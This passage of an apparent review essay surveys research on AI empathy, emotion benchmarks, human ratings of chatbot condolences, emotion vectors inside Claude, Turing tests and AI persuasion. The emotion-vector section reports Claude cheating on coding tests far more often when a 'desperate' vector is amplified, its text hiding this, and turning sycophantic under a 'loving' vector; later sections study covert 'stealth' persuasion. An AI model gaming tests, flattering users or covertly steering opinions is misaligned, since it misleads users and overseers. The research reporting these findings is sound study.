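Models may have made progress even though the two scores, 6.97 and 6.95, are nearly equal. When two people haggle over a sofa, a better price for one is a worse price for the other, so two excellent negotiators may do no better on average than two poor ones. A SOTOPIA score therefore describes a pair of models and means little unless the partner is known. The goal score also doesn't measure how a character got its way, so a bully could do well on it and lose points only on the relationship scale. GPT-5.5 apparently did not win by bullying, since the relationship improved by 2.18 points on average.

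### Comforting a simulated user

A benchmark for emotional support can score how the other person feels at the end of the conversation. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) introduced SAGE, in which a language model plays a person with a problem and estimates how that person's mood changes after each reply. The final mood is the tested model's score. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other situations and had the simulator track the relationship as well as the mood.

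EIBench rates negative emotion and the state of the relationship from 0 to 100. Each scenario specifies the user's starting point, a realistic success level, and a failure level. For example, if a user's distress starts at 80, the success level is 40, and distress ends at 60, the model has covered half the distance and scores 0.5. If the relationship starts at 45, the success level is 75, and the relationship ends at 51, the model scores 0.2. The leaderboard would show the average, 0.35, as +35. Movement towards failure gives negative scores in the same way.

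Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score of 15 models when Alibaba's Qwen3-Max played the user. It scored +56.5 at supporting a user after an outside misfortune, +43.8 at building rapport with a stranger, and +17.9 at regaining trust after its own mistake. But it scored −14.6 in scenes where it had to hold a boundary against a user pressing it to give way. All 15 models scored below zero in these scenes, so the user typically ended up worse off than at the start. Some models refused rigidly, and others wrote long, polite replies that never addressed the user's concern.

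Almost anyone who hears "no" will be annoyed, so success requires only that the user is less frustrated and still willing to talk. A small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the simulator scored +0.2, so breaking even is possible. Because the leaderboard includes no people, it is hard to say how much better a tactful human would do.

A simulated user may also react differently from a real one, which Parks and colleagues call the "simulator gap". Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro playing the user. Each simulator rated its own model more favourably. Qwen3-Max came third when it played the user itself and eleventh when DeepSeek did. Without these self-ratings, the two rankings correlated at 0.93. The researchers also had people act out the scenarios with pairs of models and choose the better one. The resulting ranking correlated with Qwen3-Max's at 0.82. The simulators'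 ratings therefore get the broad order right but don't capture some things people care about. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth with Qwen3-Max and first with people, perhaps because it tended to put itself on the user's side with phrases like "let's figure this out together".

### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

FACET tests the same models on fixed questions and in open conversation, and the results can differ greatly. GPT-5 came second of nine on the questions in both English and Chinese. In conversation, where models were ranked by comparing their replies in pairs, it came eighth in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, got only 46.9% of the English questions right but came first in English conversation and beat GPT-5 in nearly 99% of the comparisons that were not draws.

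In one scenario, a woman has cooked a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. ByteDance's Doubao model asked whether she had felt as if something was stuck in her chest when she forced a smile through dinner. It then stated what she had only implied, that he could remember a colleague's occasion and forget hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options.

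GPT-5 had read the woman correctly, so ignorance doesn't explain its reply well. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human approval teaches models to imitate the wording of empathy without the reasoning behind it. But the models that did best in conversation have had similar training. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 tended to offer solutions, which hurt it most on naturalness. Its English replies were second only to Kimi K2's at helping users regulate their emotions. If this explanation is right, developers could narrow the gap by changing the model's default style, without teaching it anything new about people.

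People also fail to act on what they know, especially when they are tired or upset. In a post about their study, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, Schlegel and colleagues suggest that models have an advantage here because they can perform at their best every time. Experiments by Fang and colleagues count against this. A chatbot does not get tired, but other material in its context can lower its score. Kevin's feelings about his promotion should not depend on who is asking, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.9% to 80.1% when its memory contained the profile of a privileged user, and to 77.4% when the user was disadvantaged.

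Real conversations are also difficult because people want different things. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026), eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on subjects such as money and friends. They recorded what they felt at each turn, what they wanted from the chatbot, and which of several replies they preferred. Eleven models then tried to predict these answers from the conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at picking the preferred reply from a pair (64.6%, against 50% for guessing) but worst at answering yes-or-no questions about how the participant wanted the chatbot to behave. Five models' rankings of the replies, including GPT-5.4's, correlated slightly negatively with the participants' own.

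All eleven models were also worse at tracking the feelings of participants with a mental health diagnosis. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.20 for these participants and 0.31 for the others. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The task wasn't easy for humans either. When three people tried to predict the participants' answers for seven of the conversations, they picked the preferred reply between 50% and 72% of the time.

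## Empathy as expressed, perceived and felt

Someone who calls a chatbot empathetic may mean that it writes kind and fitting words (*expressed empathy*), that its words make the recipient feel understood (*perceived empathy*), or that it shares the recipient's feeling or cares about it (*felt empathy*).

The bereaved woman could get any of these without the others. Her uncle, in tears himself, might tell her that at least her father had a long life. He feels a great deal but expresses it badly, and she may think he hasn't understood about the phone calls. The chatbot's question about the football expresses empathy much better, and if she thinks a cousin sent it, she will probably feel understood. That feeling may disappear when she finds out that a machine wrote it, although the words are the same.

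### How people rate AI replies

In a typical experiment, people read short replies to someone's troubles and rate how empathetic each one is, without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. They usually rate the AI replies higher. Shi and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of d = 0.55 in favour of AI from a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), *AI-Generated Empathy*. Here d is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means that a randomly chosen AI reply is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) gives the estimate as 0.54, from 19 separate results, and reports advantages of 0.37 to 0.45 in its own test of three models.

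The advantage looks larger in health care. Howcroft and colleagues, in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 studies of ChatGPT and found a standardized difference of 0.87, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. But the studies covered only written replies, which leave out a doctor's voice and manner, and the raters were proxies for patients.

The size of the advantage also depends on who writes the human replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, had people imagine situations such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died in his sleep. Participants then chose whether to read a reply from a human or from ChatGPT, and rated its empathy on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.83 points higher than those written by undergraduate research assistants,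 but only 0.18 points higher than human replies that came from trained crisis responders or had been picked for their quality. The situations and the AI's replies also differed between these studies, so the comparison is rough.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton offers an explanation that fits this pattern. He compares AI empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency for the average of many guesses to be better than most of the individual guesses. A model trained on millions of people's condolences produces something like their average, without the blunders an individual such as the uncle might make. On this account, AI should easily beat a typical writer but have a much smaller lead over a very good one.

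### The effect of an AI label

People think less of a reply when they believe that an AI wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants who were told that a human had written them rated them as more empathetic and supportive. The drop in ratings for AI-labelled replies is fairly small in some studies. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a drop of d = 0.27 for empathy, and nearly the same drop for advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI.

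*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* describes an experiment that separately varied who wrote each reply and who participants were told wrote it. Chatbot replies scored higher than physicians' replies whichever author was named, and both scored higher when the named author was a physician, so chatbot replies attributed to a physician scored highest.

With honest labels, the two effects oppose each other. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the effects cancelled out, so that people felt equally heard by a human and by an AI when they knew which was which. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found no penalty. Most evidence indicates that the penalty exists, though it may well vary with the audience and shrink as people get used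 to chatbots. Perceived empathy therefore depends partly on what the reader believes about the author, so better wording cannot fully control it.

### Choosing a human or an AI listener

People outside the laboratory usually choose whom to confide in. In Wenger and colleagues' four studies, participants chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time, even though the AI replies got higher ratings. But those ratings came from people who had just chosen the AI and may have been inclined to like it.

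Shi and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking people to choose a listener and then assigning one at random. Across three studies, 1,951 participants each recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgemental. Those who chose the AI expected about the same support from either, but much less judgement from the AI.

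The first study ended there. In the second and third, participants had a five-minute text conversation with the human or AI they had drawn, knowing which it was. The AI was GPT-4o in the second study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the third. Human and AI listeners received equivalent instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

The AI's advantage appeared almost entirely among people who had chosen it. Of these, the ones who got the AI rated the empathy they experienced 0.72 points higher than the ones who got a human, and their satisfaction 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale. People who had chosen a human were also more satisfied with the AI, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for empathy or enjoyment. This group had only 328 people, so the study could have missed a small advantage. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups, so the difference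 seems to come from how people perceived the replies rather than what the replies expressed.

Among people who talked to a human, getting the listener they wanted made no significant difference. The advantage is therefore more likely to arise because people who choose an AI already think well of it than just from the pleasure of getting their choice.

The conversations also changed whether people preferred to talk to an AI or a human. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human, and the effect held whatever they had chosen at first. Before the conversations, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI. Most of the later gap therefore comes from people who moved towards humans after talking to one, perhaps because they found the stranger much less judgemental than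 they had expected. The before-and-after comparison is approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly.

For longer-term effects, Shi and colleagues used the month-long trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose a chatbot to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The change depended on the subject of the conversations, which the researchers assigned at random:

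| Assigned subject | Would choose a chatbot, before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

This is good evidence that the subject matters and that using a chatbot every day is not enough to shift the preference. But these are stated preferences, and the researchers did not record whom people turned to in their own lives.

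### Whether empathy requires feeling

Some critics hold that AI cannot supply empathy, however well people rate it. The psychologist Anat Perry made this case in a 2023 comment, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*. In 2022, Carlos Montemayor and colleagues had argued that empathic AI in health care faces obstacles in principle, rather than technical ones that better engineering might remove. Perry and Michael Inzlicht, a leading defender of empathic AI, both co-wrote the review by Ong and colleagues, so the two sides largely agree on what the ratings are.

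The critics argue, to begin with, that empathy requires feeling. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* divides empathy into understanding another person's emotion, sharing it, and being concerned enough to help. It grants that AI may come to match people at recognising emotions. But it holds that current AI neither shares emotions nor has any concern, so a message that claims to share someone's sorrow is untrue. (Whether such messages wrongfully deceive people is a further question.)

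Perry's argument also concerns what people give up to show empathy. If a friend stays on the phone with the bereaved woman until two in the morning, she learns that she matters to him, because someone who didn't care would have hung up. A chatbot would have stayed on the line with anyone, so she can't learn from its patience how much she matters.

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help the people who receive them, leaving aside whether AI can be empathetic. They argue that people can feel cared for by something they know to be a simulation, much as they can become absorbed in a fictional character, and that people disclose more when they don't fear judgement. Human empathy is also unreliable. People tire of it, avoid giving it to strangers and favour their own group, whereas ChatGPT showed none of these failings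 when Inzlicht and colleagues tried it.

Those trials were informal, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower on a test when given a disadvantaged user's profile than when given a privileged user's, which counts against the claim of impartiality. Inzlicht and colleagues also concede several risks. For example, people who get used to tireless empathy may come to resent the limited empathy their friends can offer, and an AI that sympathises with everyone may encourage someone who is behaving badly.

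The evidence on effort partly supports each side. Wenger and colleagues found that people rated a reply as more empathetic when they thought more effort had gone into it, and this link was usually stronger for human replies, as Perry would expect. But people also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Length may be part of the reason, since the AI listeners in Shi and colleagues' experiments wrote about 57 words per message and the human listeners about 15. If so, some of the comfort people get from AI comes from overestimating how much work it did.

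A tired human counsellor is a hard case for both sides. Seeing her eighth client of the day, she listens, tells him he seems to have been carrying this alone for a long time, and asks a good question. He leaves feeling understood, though all she felt was a wish to go home.

Requiring empathy to be felt at the time seems too strict, since it would mean that the counsellor gave him none, and few people would say that she had failed him. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* makes a similar point about medicine, where empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Rejecting AI because it cannot feel means holding it to a higher standard than health care staff have to meet.

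The argument from what the counsellor gives up and risks is stronger. However little she feels, she has given this client an hour she could have spent on something else, and she would have to answer for it if she missed a sign that he was suicidal. *Why care resists coding* counts this accountability, along with first-person experience and mutual vulnerability, as part of care. A chatbot gives up nothing to talk to him, and if it misses the sign, only its makers can answer for the mistake.

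The case also raises some difficulty for Inzlicht and colleagues. If the client found out that the counsellor had been bored, he would probably be hurt, much as people rate a reply lower when they learn that an AI wrote it. He wanted her to care, not just to sound as if she did. Still, her question may have helped him, and learning that she was bored would not undo that. Expressed empathy can therefore be useful without felt empathy, although it does not give people everything they want from a listener.

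### Emotion representations inside language models

Both sides of this dispute mostly assume that chatbots feel nothing. Since at least 2023, researchers have looked inside language models for representations of emotion. The most detailed study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm". They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern characteristic of stories about that emotion.

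The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still sounded cheerful. In another test, the "loving" vector rose just before Claude's reply in all eight scenarios, including one where the user complained that Claude's last answer was useless.

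The vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues added them to Claude's activations while it was working, a technique called steering. By default, Claude politely disagreed with a user who believed their paintings predicted the future, but with the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a profound gift. On programming tasks with tests nearly impossible to pass honestly, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In one such case, the text Claude wrote while cheating showed no clear sign of desperation, so a model's text is an imperfect guide to the emotion concepts active inside it.

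Other models have similar representations. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotion patterns that were consistent across languages and used them to change the emotional tone of texts, though less reliably in Hindi. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) did comparable work on small open models and found that steering a Qwen model towards an emotion could make it produce Chinese words.

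None of this settles whether a model feels anything. As Sofroniew and colleagues point out, the same method could extract a vector for hunger or physical soreness, and nobody would conclude that Claude was hungry. The model also uses the same vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters, so if an active "sad" vector amounted to sadness, the model would be sad whenever it read about a sad character. And the vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one, though they note that their methods could have missed one.

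The steering results are better evidence of emotion than the presence of a vector alone, because they show that the representations influence behaviour roughly as emotions do in people. How much better depends on what an emotion is. If an emotion is any state that plays a certain role in thought and action, Claude has part of what is needed, but if it requires bodily responses such as a faster heartbeat, no pattern of activations would be enough. Steering experiments cannot decide between these theories, because both are compatible with the results.

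## Whether social competence is easier to build than general intelligence

Language models write condolences that people rate above those written by humans, whether or not the models feel anything. Developers achieved this without building a generally intelligent machine, one that does well at almost any intellectual task people can do. Some people conclude that social competence is easier to build than general intelligence.

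### Three meanings of "easier"

The claim that social competence is easier to build than general intelligence can mean that developers will achieve it earlier, that it takes less data and computation, or that a system can have it without general ability, much as a pocket calculator can multiply and do nothing else. One of these can be true while another is false. Developers may achieve social competence early only because companies spent heavily on it. Adding it to a system that already has general ability may also take little data and computation, even if a system without general ability can't acquire it.

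In the best-known forecast, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted in a post on 25 October 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to very strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. The following week, Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* noted that Altman had not elaborated on the outcomes. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why AI that persuades people by accident worried him more than an intentional takeover.

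Altman's forecast covers only persuasion, which is one part of social competence, and it is partly true by definition. If general intelligence includes persuasion, no system can be superhuman at general intelligence before it is superhuman at persuasion, and the same is true of chess. The forecast's substantive claim is that superhuman persuasion will come well before superhuman general intelligence.

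In *Toward Emotionally Intelligent Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2019, two Microsoft researchers hypothesised that emotional intelligence is key to making machines more general, robust and efficient. They recorded people's pulses during a driving task, trained a network to predict the body's fight-or-flight response, and used its predictions as a reward for a program learning to drive in a simulator. The program learned faster and had fewer collisions. This is decent evidence that something like fear can speed up learning, but it has little to do with handling other people. Language models have since become far more general without any such reward.

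### Reasons to expect it to be easier

Human writing is full of social behaviour such as consoling, flattering and sulking, so pretraining gives a network a lot of practice at imitating it. This shows in the Turing test, in which an interrogator chats with a person and a machine and must identify the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to expose the machine. They suggest that models can easily imitate such answers because their training text contains so much about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

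But text leaves out much of social life. An advice column prints the letter and the reply but seldom reports what happened afterward. People also don't write down most of what they notice about each other. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The training text also contains plenty of mathematics, so the supply of text explains why models are good at social language but not why they should be better at it than at anything else.

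Another reason is that ordinary users can tell whether they feel understood. A developer can quickly collect a thousand opinions on a condolence message, whereas few people can judge a new proof in topology. But people may feel understood by a program that has understood nothing, as ELIZA's users did, and they are poor judges of other things that matter in a conversation. In the persuasion experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

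People readily attribute minds to machines and fill in what a system leaves out, so it can seem more socially competent than it is. But this tendency helps a weak program less than ELIZA's reputation suggests. When Jones and Bergen asked interrogators to choose which was human, ELIZA or a real person, the interrogators chose ELIZA only 23% of the time, and some of those who did explained that an AI would not have been so rude.

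Finally, short exchanges are easy, but they make up only part of social life. A condolence, for example, needs a few apt sentences and no plan or memory. This doesn't show that social competence as a whole is easy to build, just as easy sums don't show that mathematics is easy.

### Reasons to expect it to be harder

Suppose the bereaved woman's brother offers to buy her half of their father's house. He may want to spare her the trouble of selling it, he may have heard that prices are about to rise, or his marriage may be failing and he needs somewhere to live. He may not be sure of his motive himself, and he will choose his words according to what he thinks she suspects. If she accepts, she may not find out for years whether it was a mistake, and she will never find out what would have happened if she had refused.

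In his 1976 essay *The Social Function of Intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that primates became so intelligent because of the demands of social life. He was puzzled that apes in laboratories could solve problems much harder than any they seemed to face when looking for food in the wild. He proposed that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes. A social animal has to predict how others will respond to what it does, using evidence that is ambiguous and that changes as a result of its own actions. This idea is now known as the social intelligence hypothesis. If it is right, coping with social life requires general intelligence, and an AI system without it would not cope.

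Biologists still dispute the hypothesis. Robin Dunbar found that primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex for the size of their brain, but a 2017 analysis by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The argument also applies imperfectly to machines, because natural selection had to produce social skill from scratch, while a language model learns from text written by people who already had it. Humphrey's reasoning is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to deal with people than to how hard it is to imitate someone doing so.

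Both sides can appeal to Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but had great difficulty giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because natural selection has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is hard for us because it evolved recently.

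Moravec's paradox shows that the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to the effort of building a machine to do it, but not whether social competence is easier to build than general intelligence. Moravec reasoned that old, effortless human skills would be hard to build into machines. Hearing anger in a voice is such a skill, and the low scores of voice systems on acted emotions fit his reasoning. But small talk is effortless for people too, and chatbots could make small talk before they could reliably multiply two long numbers. When Moravec was writing, programmers mostly had to spell out a skill in rules, which favoured skills whose rules people could state. A system that learns depends more on examples and on some way of scoring its attempts.

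### Rewards that can be checked

What a model learns from its attempts depends heavily on how they are graded. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to prove a hard theorem, and one is correct. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, accepts that one and rejects the other 999. Rewarding the accepted proof makes the model slightly more likely to write correct ones. If the theorem has been stated correctly, good writing does not help a wrong proof pass.

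If a reader replaced the checker, she might pass every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones because they look right. She would then pass about 51 proofs, 50 of them wrong. Training on her verdicts would mostly teach the model to write wrong proofs that look right.

A user who rates a chatbot's replies resembles this reader, and how much harm her errors do depends on how common good replies are. If she approves every good reply and 5% of the bad ones, and 500 of 1,000 condolences are kind and apt, she will approve 525, of which 95% are good. Ratings can therefore teach a model to console someone. But if the woman asks whether to accept her brother's offer, and only ten of 1,000 replies contain advice that would serve her well, she will approve about 60, and five out of six of those will be bad. These numbers are invented, and 5% probably understates her error rate, because users' mistakes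 aren't random. A reply that calls her brother selfish may please her if she is already angry with him, and the harm will come later, when nobody is collecting ratings.

Checkable rewards explain much of what AI achieved in mathematics in 2026. In September, for example, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Marriage counselling has no obvious equivalent, since no program can check whether a marriage has been saved.

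Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. For their own evidence, they had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests by the evaluation organisation METR. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

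Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He puts AI only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts on one set of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in the first half of 2028. His more general point, that verifiability is a matter of degree, seems right and matters a great deal for social skills. Feedback on a friendship takes years, but an experimenter can find out in fifteen minutes whether an attempt to change someone's mind worked, by asking for the person's opinion before and after. Persuasion therefore has a reward almost as convenient as a proof checker's, and we should expect AI to be better at it than at social life in general.

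### Passing as human

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a test of intelligence, but people now use it mostly to probe social behaviour. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about things such as opinions, emotions, humour and experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online panel, played 1,023 games. Some models received only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To address the objection that five minutes is too short, Jones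 and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes with 205 new participants. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5.

| System | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
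| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

A system that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 did better than that because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human being, and its persona, a shy teenager who uses slang, fits that idea better than many real people do. The humans in the experiment had no such persona. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

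A replication in Finland gives some reason to doubt this. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to write a suitable prompt, and added only the length of the human's answer. The prompt called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and no lists. The researchers had predicted that Finnish judges would catch the model, because training text contains much less Finnish than English and colloquial Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

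With only 36 judges, this result is also compatible with a true success rate of about two in three, so it is weaker evidence than the American experiments. The judges' reasons are more informative, because in 23 cases a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author and was right in only two. Segersven and Henttonen note that a 2025 implementation of the test by Temtsin and colleagues produced a different result.

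All of these experiments involve strangers who will never talk again. An interrogator cannot check whether the witness keeps a promise, and the only shared past they can ask about is what any two students or any two Finns have in common.

### Changing people's minds

AI systems now persuade people in text conversations better than human experts do. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, British participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was made up of the top 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament.

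The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.6 more than the tournament's best, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than ordinary people. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, while those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group.

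The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Differences in the number of claims could explain most of the gap between AI and human persuaders, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

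Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also found that information mattered most, in an earlier and larger set of experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. They told models to use one of several strategies, and supplying facts and evidence worked best. Deep canvassing, which draws out the other person's own experience, did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that other studies disagree about how much such tailoring helps, and that most of this research concerns public policy and uses samples from the United States and Britain.

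So a system can be superhuman at persuasion, as these experiments measure it, without being superhuman at understanding people. The AI's advantage came mostly from writing a great many claims very quickly, which is closer to the traditional strengths of computers than to tact. Speed was not its only strength, though. At human speed it still matched world-class debaters, and in the fundraising experiment people found it more empathetic than the canvassers.

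Both effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The latest field experiment suggests that everyday use offers few openings for persuasion of this kind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 Americans four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but finished with a single conversation with a chatbot that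 openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks with the stealthy chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about one percentage point and 21 points, respectively. The stealthy chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in an average of only two or three conversations per person. It never came up for 40% of the group, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics.

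These results are reassuring about one kind of covert influence. They are weaker evidence about a companion someone confides in every night, because its chances to influence that person would be personal and much more numerous than those involving basic income. They do show that a result from a paid 15-minute session can't simply be multiplied by the number of conversations people have.

### Earlier, cheaper or separable

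The evidence best supports the claim that social competence comes earlier than general intelligence if the claim is limited to short text conversations. Models could pass as human for five minutes by 2025 and out-argue champion debaters by 2026, while they still trailed people at open-ended research. Altman's forecast has therefore come true in a limited form, but it is too early to tell whether persuasion came "well before" superhuman general intelligence, which does not exist yet. AI's results in mathematics also arrived at about the same time as its victories over debaters, so social skill was not unusually early. AI has had no comparable success so far in the longer and harder parts of social life. For instance, when 15 models had to hold a boundary with a simulated user, all of them typically made matters worse.

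The best evidence on how much computation social competence requires comes from the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with roughly a fiftieth of the computation used for GPT-4o, had about two-thirds of GPT-4o's effect. The researchers then had the small model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and used a reward model to choose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This made the small model as persuasive as GPT-4o, or slightly more so.

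The small model relied on a large one, because the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 further conversations with people. More fundamentally, the results can't show that social competence is easier to build than general intelligence, because nobody has built general intelligence yet and we don't know how hard it is. They support the modest claim that a fairly small model can acquire much of the skill of persuading strangers about politics.

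There is little support for the claim that a system can be socially competent without general ability. The systems that passed as human or beat the debaters were large, general-purpose models, while ELIZA, the only purely conversational program in these tests, lost badly. When researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive. On one emotional test, models' scores correlated almost perfectly with their results in academic subjects. Models trained to reason at length were no better than others at pursuing social goals, which shows that general ability may not be enough for social skill, not that it is unnecessary.

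A system that dealt well with people but could do little else would be convincing evidence that social competence is easier to build than general intelligence. Small models that held users' attention on the companion app Chai come closer to this than anything in these experiments, but keeping users in a conversation is a much narrower skill than treating them well.

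## How users' feelings become a training target

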